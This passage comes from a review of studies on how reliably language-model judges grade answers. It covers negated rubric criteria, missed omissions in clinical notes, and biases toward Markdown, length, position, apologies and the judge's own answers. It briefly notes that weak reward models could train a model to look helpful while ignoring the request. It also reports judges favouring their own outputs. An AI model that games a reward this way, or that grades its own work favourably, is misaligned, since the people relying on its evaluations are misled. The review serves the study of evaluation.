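Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, report much worse results for rubric grading. They took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from two models, Gemma and Llama, and had Mistral 7B reverse the meaning of one criterion for each. They then had Qwen 2.5 7B grade each answer against the original and the reversed criterion, expecting the verdict to change every time.

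| Verdicts on the two criteria | Gemma answers | Llama answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |

The breakdown of these figures points to something other than the severe negation blindness they seem to show. A judge that overlooked the reversal would repeat its "met" verdicts as well as its "not met" verdicts, but the verdicts that stayed the same were nearly all "not met". Of the Gemma answers that first got "met", 84% or 94% changed to "not met" after the reversal. For Llama, the figure is 69% or 89%. There are two possible figures for each model because Bagaria and colleagues give two counts for the changed verdicts without saying which direction each one refers to, but the conclusion is similar either way.

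One likely reason is that many reversed criteria were contraries, meaning that an answer could fail both the original and the reversed version. If "advises the user to call an ambulance" became "advises the user not to call an ambulance", an answer that never mentions an ambulance meets neither, and a sound judge should return "not met" both times. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the meaning had been reversed, but a contrary could pass that check. The judge may also have tended to answer "not met", which would produce the same pattern.

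Hwang and colleagues tested the same judge model and found that it contradicted itself on only 16.7% of items on average. In Bagaria and colleagues' test, it failed to change its verdict in 68% to 83% of cases. The tasks differed, and Bagaria and colleagues list a temperature of 1.0 for all their model queries, which makes answers more random than the temperature of 0 that Hwang and colleagues used. Still, a gap this large suggests that much of the apparent failure came from the reversed criteria or the setup.

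A second experiment avoids the problem of contraries. Mistral 7B wrote two answers for each of about 500 conversations, one meant to meet a criterion and one meant to violate it. The criterion was the same for both answers, so the judge should have passed only the one meant to meet it.

| Verdicts on the two answers | Share of 493 pairs |
|---|---|
| Passed only the answer meant to meet the criterion | 37.7% |
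| Passed only the answer meant to violate it | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 21.7% |
| Passed neither | 22.7% |

Overall, the judge passed 59% of the answers meant to meet the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. Coin flips would put 25% of pairs in each row, so the judge did only slightly better than chance. Mistral may have caused some of the failures, because a small model can easily write an answer that misses its target. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand but don't report how many were faulty. They also did no repeat runs to measure how much of the inconsistency was random.

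This is a poor result for Qwen 2.5 7B as a judge of health answers, but it says little about larger or newer judges.

### Predicting verdicts from the criterion alone

Bagaria and colleagues also found that they could often predict a verdict without seeing the answer. They trained PubMedBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, to predict Qwen's verdicts from the text of each criterion. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 50% for always predicting the same verdict. The published precision and recall don't quite fit the accuracy figures, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Simpler classifiers based on word frequencies also did better than always predicting the most common verdict.

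The paper treats this as a sign that the wording of rubrics affects verdicts independently of the answers. That may be true, but even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria alone. Most answers mention seeing a doctor and few give an exact starting dose, so a classifier can learn that criteria requiring the first are usually met and those requiring the second usually aren't.

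Words such as "not" and "fail" were much more common in criteria that the judge marked "not met". This too could be correct grading, because such words often describe faults, and a decent answer avoids most faults. Training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts would help test this. If those verdicts were just as predictable, the wording would not be biasing the judge. Bagaria and colleagues did not make this comparison, but they acknowledge that differences in difficulty could explain the result, which is why they ran the reversal experiments.

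### When "met" means a bad answer

Negative criteria create another chance for confusion because they describe faults. In the earlier example, a patient on warfarin asks about taking ibuprofen. Suppose the rubric takes away 4 points if the answer "says that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin". The judge has to report whether the answer says this. If it reports whether the answer is good instead, it gets both of these cases wrong:

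| Answer | Correct verdict | Points | Verdict if the judge grades quality | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better not. Together they raise your risk of bleeding." | Not met | 0 | Met | −4 |
| "Go ahead, it's safe." | Met | −4 | Not met | 0 |

The good answer loses 4 points and the dangerous one loses none. A developer who used these scores for training would reward the fault that the criterion was meant to discourage.

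The HealthBench grader prompt warns against this mistake. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reproduce a version of the prompt in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. It tells the judge to return whether the criterion is met, "and not whether the response is good or not", and that a good answer should get "false" on a criterion with negative points. They also wrote a version that grades up to three criteria at once and prints the points beside each negative one. That version includes a worked example in which an assistant tells an unconscious user to stay at home. The criterion "fails to give the user accurate information" carries −5 points, and the correct verdict is "true".

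The judge prompt for LexRubric, a benchmark of Chinese legal questions (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *LEXRUBRIC*), explains the rule for negative criteria at length, gives two worked examples, and ends by telling the judge whether the current criterion is negative. It also warns that a negative criterion may mention things a good answer would include, and tells the judge to look only for the fault it describes.

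The warning makes sense because some of these criteria are complicated. One deducts 8 points if an answer accepts that the parties had agreed on a private loan "without questioning that characterization or providing counterarguments". To apply it correctly, the judge has to find that something is missing, return "true", and let the scoring formula deduct the points.

Even a judge that understands the rule can treat positive and negative criteria differently. Under the LexRubric prompt, the judge must return "false" if the match is too general or needs a lot of interpretation. This is strict for positive criteria, because a vague answer earns no points, but lenient for negative ones, because a vaguely expressed fault is not penalized. A judge that tends to answer no, as OpenAI's models did slightly in Hwang's test, would likewise give too little credit for good content and miss some of the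 faults.

Rewriting every fault as a positive criterion, such as "does not say that ibuprofen is safe", would not fully solve this, because it puts a "not" into the criterion and changes the scoring. If a rubric has positive criteria worth 5 and 3 points and a fault worth −4, an empty answer scores 0. If the rubric instead gives 4 points for avoiding the fault, an empty answer scores 4 out of 12, or 33%.

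### Error rates on negative criteria

The agreement figures in both papers combine positive and negative criteria, so it is hard to tell how often judges make this mistake. Chen and colleagues compared their judge, Qwen 3.6 27B, with three legal experts and found 79.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. Plesner and colleagues compared 52 candidate judges with Claude Opus 4.6 on HealthBench criteria. Agreement ranged from 50.9% to 95.5%, excluding one model that almost never returned a verdict. Two people reviewed 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no errors, but a sample that small could easily contain few negative criteria that were met.

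A judge's overall agreement can be high even if it often gets negated criteria wrong. In the study of Google's medical summaries, about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. If a judge gave the opposite verdict on one in five of those and made no other errors, its overall agreement would still be about 94%.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting false-accept and false-reject rates for each checklist item, measured against known correct labels. For negative criteria, the sample would need many answers that contain the fault, or the rate of missed faults would be estimated from only a few cases.

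## Does a judge notice when the text reverses or omits a fact?

A judge that interprets its question correctly can still miss an error in the text it grades. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, tested this by planting errors in good answers. They had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, answer several hundred questions and then rewrite the answers so that each new version contained one kind of error, such as misspellings, wrong sums, reversed facts or missing facts. Graduate students checked the altered answers. The set also included 516 harmless edits, mostly paraphrases, that should not lower the score.

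GPT-4-Turbo then scored the original and altered answers separately. The table shows how often an edit did not change the score. It covers 91 reversed facts and 69 removed facts, all needed in the answers.

| Prompt for the judge | Reversed fact | Removed fact | Harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 57% | 94% | 83% |
| Score with explanation | 46% | 64% | 71% |
| Explanation and rubric | 65% | 99% | 96% |
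| Explanation, one named aspect | 65% | 99% | 96% |
| Explanation, named aspect and rubric | 69% | 99% | 97% |

The judge caught some of the reversed facts, but under four of the five prompts it reacted to a missing fact less often than to a harmless edit. (The comparison is rough, because the harmless edits came from all types of question and the other two columns only from factual ones.)

The prompts partly explain the 99% figures. Both rubric prompts used a scale of 1 to 3, which leaves little room to mark down a small fault, though widening it to 1 to 5 helped only slightly. On factual questions, the "named aspect" was hallucination, meaning made-up content. Leaving out a fact doesn't add made-up content, so a judge that followed this prompt literally would not lower the score for it.

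Showing the judge both answers side by side helped more with reversals than with omissions. Under the prompt that worked best for reversals, GPT-4-Turbo failed to prefer the original answer in 27% of comparisons with a reversed version and 87% of comparisons with a version missing a fact. When the judge had the original as a reference answer, it gave full marks to none of the 91 reversed answers and to 36 of the 69 answers missing a fact.

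Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, 2024 models from Google and Anthropic, also missed more removed facts than reversed ones when asked for a score with an explanation. Among the answers it scored, Llama 3 70B instead missed more reversals (88%) than removals (73%).

### Reversals and omissions need separate tests

The warfarin answer from earlier shows why a tester should keep the two faults apart:

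| Answer | "Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding" | "Makes a false claim about bleeding" |
|---|---|---|
| "Better not. Together they raise your risk of bleeding." | Met | Not met |
| "Go ahead. Together they do not raise your risk of bleeding." | Not met | Met |
| "Better not. Ask your pharmacist about paracetamol." | Not met | Not met |

The reversed answer contains a false sentence, which the judge can catch if it reads the "not" correctly. The incomplete answer contains nothing false, so the judge has to know what the answer should have said to notice the omission. No judge, however good, will catch the omission if its criterion covers only false claims.

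A researcher on an AI safety project found a case of this while checking thirty verdicts by hand. The guidelines instructed the judge to look for false claims about a certain subject, but the answer discussed a different one. The judge wrote in its explanation that the answer had failed to address the question, then passed it because there were no claims about the subject to assess. The judge had noticed the omission, so a more perceptive model would not have helped. The guidelines needed a second criterion, such as "addresses the subject of the question". Without one, the project's failure rate would leave out every answer that failed this way.

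The two tests also need different controls. For a reversal, an invariance test, such as paraphrasing the text, is enough. For an omission, the tester has to check that the fact mattered and that the text doesn't state it elsewhere. The second check is hard in long documents.

### Clinical notes with one planted error

The most detailed test of omissions concerns AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three published audits of such notes. Companies often use a judge to read each note alongside the transcript and flag problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether such a judge catches omissions, mainly using OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

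They used language models to list the facts in each transcript and to repair a note until it covered them. They then planted a single error in a copy of each note, so every flawed note had a "clean twin". Of the 500 flawed notes, 298 had a fact removed and 202 had something added or altered. The main results cover 495 pairs, because a program for improving prompts had already used consultations from the other five.

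The eight judge designs combine three choices. The judge checked either accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness, gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and judged each note either once or eight times.

| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired: added or altered | Paired: omitted | Omissions flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
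| Accuracy | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The "paired" columns measure paired discrimination, which is the share of pairs where the flawed note scores below its clean twin, plus half of the ties. A coin flip gives 0.5. For example, the judge that scored accuracy and completeness once gave the flawed note a lower score in 27% of the omission pairs and the same score in 63%:

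0.27 + ½ × 0.63 = 0.585

In practice, a judge sees a single note with no clean version to compare it with, so the last two columns matter more to a hospital. They show how often each judge flagged notes with an omission and how often it flagged clean ones. The best scoring judge flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean notes, a difference small enough to be chance. The yes-or-no judges that checked completeness caught over 40% of the omissions, but they also flagged about a third of the clean notes. Moving the threshold would not fix this, because the two groups of scores overlap almost completely.

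Half of these designs only had to check accuracy, so their low scores on omissions were expected. The four that also checked completeness still scored much lower on omissions (0.54 to 0.63) than on added or altered content (0.79 to 0.94).

### Rewording, voting and reasoning

Asking the judge eight times made it more decisive but not much more accurate. For the design in the worked example, the share of omission pairs it ordered correctly rose from 27% to 43%, but the share it ordered incorrectly also rose, from about 10% to 16%. Repeated votes can average out random errors, but they don't help if the judge never looks for the missing fact.

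Changing the prompt's wording had a small effect. Fox and colleagues also tested a judge from their company's own product, whose prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised the share of omissions flagged from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%, so the instruction was useful even though the judge remained weak. An automatic optimiser, which rewrites a prompt based on the judge's mistakes, produced no improvement on new consultations.

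All of these judges ran without reasoning. With extended reasoning on a subset of 131 omission pairs, the single-call judge that scored accuracy and completeness improved from 0.570 to 0.670. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with minimal reasoning and a similar prompt, also did better, flagging 19% to 21% of the notes with omissions and only 1% to 4% of the clean ones. The near-total failure on single notes therefore applies to GPT-5.4 without reasoning. Both models detected added or altered content better than omissions, and reasoning seemed to widen that gap for GPT-5.4 because it also improved detection of added and altered content.

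### Why an absence is hard to see

Fox and colleagues borrow their explanation from *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025). A model's attention heads can attend to added or altered text because it occupies a position in the input, but deleted text leaves no position to attend to.

Fu and colleagues tested 14 models on poems, lists of numbers and code changes. They removed about a tenth of the lines, gave the model both versions and asked it to list the missing lines. A simple program could do this perfectly. They measured performance with F1, a score that falls when the model misses a deleted line or lists one that is still there. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the best average, 71.2%, and GPT-4o scored 42.0%.

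Three of the models also had to find lines that the researchers had inserted. On poems they scored about 99%, while their scores for deleted lines ranged from 30% to 74%. The real difference is probably smaller, because the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter* and must have stood out in a poem.

To test the attention explanation, the researchers marked each gap with the words "missing line". Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. These gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, since showing where to look would help any reader. GPT-4.1-mini still failed often with every gap marked, so it must have had other problems too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% on the number lists without any markers, so attention does not make the task impossible.

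Judging clinical notes is harder than this test because the judge has no complete note to compare with. It must work out from a long conversation which facts belonged in the note.

People may not have the same gap between catching omissions and catching factual errors. In a study by Biro and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They did about equally poorly on both types, catching about a quarter to a third of the omissions and roughly the same share of the factual errors. The comparison with judges is loose because the physicians were reviewing a different kind of text.

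### Listing the facts first

If the trouble is that "is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing to look for, then a list of specific facts should help. "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" is a question about something that is either in the text or not. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline around this idea:

1. Claude Opus 5 reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
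2. GPT-5.5 removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. GPT-5.4 reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. GPT-5.5 looks again for the absent facts and has to quote the note if it finds one.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

How the verdicts are combined matters a great deal. When the researchers averaged them into one score instead of applying the rule about critical facts, clean notes scored 95.3% and notes with an omission scored 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. With the threshold set to give 2.1% false alarms, the average caught 7.6% of omissions in the subset, while the rule caught 20.6% from the same verdicts.

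Asking for a separate verdict on each fact also helped more than providing the list of facts. When an ordinary judge was given the list but still had to give one overall score, its paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler pipeline, which listed the facts and returned a verdict on each, reached 0.786 with no reasoning in the checking step.

The other successful method used a single prompt containing an instruction, written by the optimiser, to mentally list the important facts and then check the note for each one. Without reasoning, this prompt did no better than the others. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave nearly all the clean notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower.

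| | Pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

The pipeline is stronger evidence than the single prompt that listing facts works. The single prompt had a paired score of 0.669, and the ordinary prompt scored 0.670 with the same amount of reasoning, so the inventory instruction may have contributed little. Nobody tested whether the "below 10" rule would also work with the ordinary prompt.

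### What these methods still miss

Even the better method misses more than 60% of the omissions. It does worst when the note states a fact twice and only the main statement is missing. The single prompt flagged 4 of 57 such notes, which is close to its false-alarm rate, and the pipeline flagged none.

Whether these are failures is debatable. A doctor who reads the whole note can still find the fact, and a judge asked whether the note contains it should answer yes. Fox and colleagues reply that the surviving copy was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 cases in the full set, so a reader who checks only the expected section would miss it. That seems a fault of organisation, which a criterion such as "lists the allergy under allergies" would test directly. Excluding these 57 notes raises the detection rates to about 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the single prompt.

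The pipeline checks whether the transcript's facts appear in the note, but not whether the note's claims appear in the transcript. When the researchers averaged its verdicts into a score, its paired discrimination on added or altered content was 0.661, below all eight ordinary designs. The single prompt, which checks in both directions, scored 0.978. A team using the pipeline would need a second judge to look for invented content.

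### Objections to the clinical benchmark

All 202 of the benchmark's pairs with added or altered content came from an earlier version, but the researchers built 185 of the 293 omission pairs in the main results later, by a different method. When they counted only these newer omissions, the best ordinary judge's gap between the two kinds of error grew from 0.305 to 0.329. This is reassuring, but they had no newly built additions or alterations for comparison.

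The halves also differ in severity. More than nine in ten of the added or altered errors were critical, compared with about half of the omissions, and a judge might reasonably take more marks off for a worse error. But severity explains only a small part of the gap, because on critical omissions alone the best ordinary judge scored 0.683, against 0.939 for added or altered content.

Another concern is that the pipeline resembles how the researchers built the benchmark. Both list the facts in a transcript, and both use Claude Opus 5 for much of the work. A cruder fact-checking method, with its own prompts and GPT-5.4 listing the facts, reached 0.817 on omissions, so the benefit doesn't depend on sharing a model with the benchmark. But that method flagged almost every clean note under its own rule, so it is better evidence for listing facts than for the pipeline's detection rates.

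Fox and colleagues designed the pipeline and work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. Fox, the lead author and a physician, reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. He agreed with the pipeline every time, without knowing which system had produced which verdict. The team has released the benchmark, prompts and verdicts, so others can check the results.

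The detection rates also changed when the researchers moved to 261 notes from commercial scribes. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of those in which an earlier review had found no fault. The pipeline flagged 51.7% and 22.4%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the review missed. After the researchers reset the threshold on these notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The best ordinary judge, at its original threshold, caught 29.9% with a false-alarm rate of 9.8%.

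## How far do style, length and order change a verdict?

A judge can also go wrong by reacting to a surface cue, a feature irrelevant to what it is grading. Researchers look for this with invariance tests, which change only the cue and check whether the verdict changes. Most of the evidence concerns formatting, length, the order of the answers, tone, and whether the judge wrote one of the answers.

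*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports several of these tests, run on five judges between April and June 2025. In the tests of formatting and length, the two answers in a pair had essentially the same content, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the answer with the cue, minus the share in which it picked the other. A judge with no preference scores 0, and one that always picks the answer with the cue scores +1. The last column comes from a separate check on length, in which one answer was better than the other.

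| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter | Chose the complete answer over a cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

### Formatting

For the formatting test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two versions of its answer to each of 50 questions, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown.

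Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one always uses Markdown and the other never does. If a tie counts as half a win, a judge with a score of b gives the Markdown model a win rate of (1 + b) / 2. That is 88% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 55% with GPT-4o.

The preference depends heavily on the subject. On maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time, but on creative writing they scored only +0.25 and 0. GPT-4o's low average hides preferences in both directions, since it scored +0.40 on factual questions and −0.45 on creative writing. (Each of these figures rests on 20 comparisons.)

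Headings and lists may help people read a technical answer, so Soumik also checked what people preferred. Two annotators, one of them Soumik, chose between the Markdown and prose versions of 30 answers. They picked Markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, about as often as if both had chosen at random. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked Markdown 97% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3 70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama's figure understates its preference, because it called most of the remaining pairs ties and picked prose only 3% of the time. Because there were only two annotators, a larger study could easily change the human figure, though probably not to as high as 97%.

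### Length

Length is harder to test because longer answers often contain more useful information. Soumik used two kinds of pairs to separate length from completeness. In 50 expansion pairs, a model had padded a short answer with elaboration but no new facts, raising the average length from 64 words to 178. In 25 truncation pairs, Soumik cut a full answer of about 485 words to roughly 40% of its length, so the longer answer was more complete. A judge that chooses by completeness should pick the longer answer only in the truncation pairs, while one that chooses by length should pick it in both.

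Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o seemed to judge answers on completeness, while Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer answer in both tests. Soumik takes the high truncation scores of Llama and the Gemini models as evidence that they can also recognise a complete answer, but a judge that always chose the longer answer would score 100% on that test. Testing whether they recognise completeness or just prefer length would require pairs in which the shorter answer is more complete.

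The differences between judges are also less certain than they look in the table. Claude's −0.12 comes from a margin of six verdicts out of 50, which could be chance. Order may have affected the scores too. The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 expansion pairs, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score +0.36 even if length had no effect on its verdicts.

Soumik also tried a more detailed prompt that asked for reasoning and rubric scores, and ran it on each pair in both orders. With this prompt, all five judges favoured longer answers, from +0.14 for Claude to +0.56 for Llama, and GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.28. The rubric included completeness and depth of reasoning, which may have led the judges to reward length. How much a judge favours length therefore seems to depend on the prompt as well as the model, and a team should measure it with the prompt it plans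 to use.

### Order

Soumik tested the effect of order by showing each judge the same answer as both A and B. No judge favoured either position by more than 0.04. This is an easy test, though, because a judge that detects identical answers can return a tie.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested order on both identical and different replies. They asked 11 judges which of two replies was safer, using 2,303 pairs of replies to prompts about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. The table gives their results, in percentage points, for order and for an apology at the start of a reply. For order, a positive number means the judge favoured the first reply, and a negative number the second. For the apology, a positive number means the judge favoured the reply that apologised.

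| Judge | Order, identical replies | Order, different replies | Apology, same reply | Apology, different replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +5 | −4 | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | −15 | +83 | +13 |
| GPT-4o mini | +1 | −23 | +76 | +12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −11 | −29 | +67 | +10 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1 | −16 | +46 | +4 |
| Llama 3 70B | +9 | +18 | +66 | +6 |
| Llama 3 8B | +64 | +4 | +48 | +12 |
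| Mistral Large | 0 | −12 | +39 | +1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +1 | −1 | +40 | +5 |
| Command R Plus | 0 | +13 | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −36 | 0 | −49 | −8 |

Testing a judge on identical replies is a poor guide to how order affects its verdicts in real comparisons. GPT-4o mini showed almost no preference between identical replies but favoured the second by 23 points when they differed. Llama 3 8B had a large preference between identical replies and a small one between different replies.

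In Soumik's results on MT-Bench, GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 4% to 21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3% to 14% when verdicts that changed with the order of the answers counted as ties. Most of the extra ties must have come from these order-dependent verdicts.

As with negated questions, inconsistent verdicts can cancel out, leaving no overall preference for either position. Testers therefore need to report how often the verdict changes when the order is swapped, as well as any overall preference.

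### Tone

For the apology test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant copied each reply and added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" at the start. They left the rest unchanged, so if the original contained ten tweets promoting a conspiracy theory, the copy did too. Most of the judges called the apologetic version safer. GPT-4 Turbo favoured it by 97 points in the paper's table and by "up to 98%" in its text. One likely reason is that models usually apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so an apology often accompanies a safe reply.

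This figure exaggerates the effect on real comparisons, because when two texts are otherwise identical, even a very slight preference can decide every verdict. In a second test, the researchers added the apology to all the replies from one of two models and measured the change in that model's win rate. The largest shift, again for GPT-4 Turbo, was 15 points, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two models that are about equally safe.

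The apology barely changed Command R Plus's verdicts in either test. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant work at Cohere, which makes that model, but they also report that Cohere's smaller Command R strongly favored answers without apologies.

Ending a reply with a friendly offer of further help shifted win rates by at most 2 points, as did paraphrasing it in more words. Adding a fake source lowered a model's win rate by up to 8 points. The researchers find this puzzling, but the judges may have been right. A fake source can make a reply more harmful, because a false claim is more persuasive when it seems to come from academic research.

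### When style competes with correctness

Surface cues do more damage if they can outweigh a real difference in quality. This was the idea behind the adversarial part of LLMBar, the 2023 benchmark whose negated instructions came up earlier. In its 319 pairs, the answer that fails to follow the instruction often looks more impressive. Zeng and colleagues built them in four ways:

- **Neighbor (134 pairs):** they found a similar instruction in the same dataset and used its answer as the tempting wrong one.
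- **GPTInst (92 pairs):** GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction, and ChatGPT answered it.
- **GPTOut (47 pairs):** GPT-4 wrote an answer that looked good but was unhelpful or wrong.
- **Manual (46 pairs):** the researchers wrote the pairs themselves.

In one Neighbor pair, the instruction is to calculate the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The correct answer is just "96". The other answer explains in two sentences how to find the surface area of any cube and ends with the formula 6s², but never gives the number.

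With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of 100 ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 32.0%, though the researchers had again kept pairs it tended to get wrong. Two human experts agreed on 95% of a sample of the adversarial pairs, so the right answer was usually clear to a careful reader. Two reward models got only 31% and 38% right, so training with them could reward a model for looking helpful while ignoring the request.

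Judges in 2025 still made many mistakes on LLMBar. Using a simple prompt on 200 pairs, Soumik measured accuracies from 66.5% for Llama 3.3 70B to 83.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones, because Soumik allowed ties and counted them as errors, and the sample may have included some of the ordinary pairs.

LLMBar doesn't show whether a judge picks the wrong answer because it prefers the polish or because it misses the detail that makes the answer wrong. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effects of style and correctness separately. They took answers from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model and changed one thing at a time. GPT-4o mini then compared each version with answers from GPT-4.

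| Change to the answers | Share of the original score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge marked answers down far more for sarcasm than for factual errors, but the sarcastic version changed the tone of the whole answer, while the wrong version changed only one fact. People would probably dislike an obnoxious answer too. GPT-4o mini may also have missed many of the errors, as GPT-4-Turbo often did with the reversed facts described earlier. If so, the results don't necessarily show that the judge gives tone more weight than accuracy, and a judge that is better at checking facts might give quite different scores.

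Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate the answers on five criteria and give an overall preference. Across the models they compared, the style score had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, where 1 is the maximum. Correctness had a correlation of 0.88, safety 0.73 and conciseness 0.11. The researchers conclude that the judges give style too much weight. Alternatively, each judge may have formed a general impression of an answer and used it for both the style and overall scores.

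### Preference for the judge's own answers

Judges often compare their own answers with those of other models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that the better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text. However, a good model may also prefer its own answers because they are better.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated these cases by using maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. They had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, when Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own answer, it was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

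Both figures can be true because Qwen was seldom the one that was wrong, so most of its choices would have been right even if it had always chosen itself. The 86% figure is therefore a better measure of whether the judge is fair.

Even that figure doesn't prove favouritism. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. For each question that a judge had answered wrongly, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and kept the same competing answer. They then compared the judge's votes in the two cases:

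self-preference = probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for another model's wrong answer

On maths problems, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% and other models' wrong answers about 34%, a self-preference of 20 points, though this comes from only 20 questions. Across 37,448 comparisons in nine datasets, a control that replaced the judge's own answer accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference. The result was similar when the replacement contained the same wrong answer as the judge's own, so the judges weren't just repeating a mistaken belief.

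The remaining preference varied a lot. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it was 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B and close to zero for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's, by about 18 points on one set of news summaries and about 23 on another. Most judges in this study were open models from 2024, so the 90% figure may not apply to newer ones.

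In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 more recent models on open-ended questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good answers from the others, in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times. To measure self-preference, the researchers took the rate at which a model chose its own answer and subtracted the rate at which it chose a given answer when it had written neither.

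Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest self-preference. It chose its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons, about 31 points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of comparisons, about 23 points below its baseline of 42.2%.

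More capable judges were not reliably fairer. DeepSeek V3.2 and an earlier version, V3-0324, both picked the better answer 82% of the time when one answer was much better, but V3.2 had a self-preference of 23 points and V3-0324 only 2. Among the 13 models that scored at least 80% on this test, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points and four favoured others' answers by more than 8.

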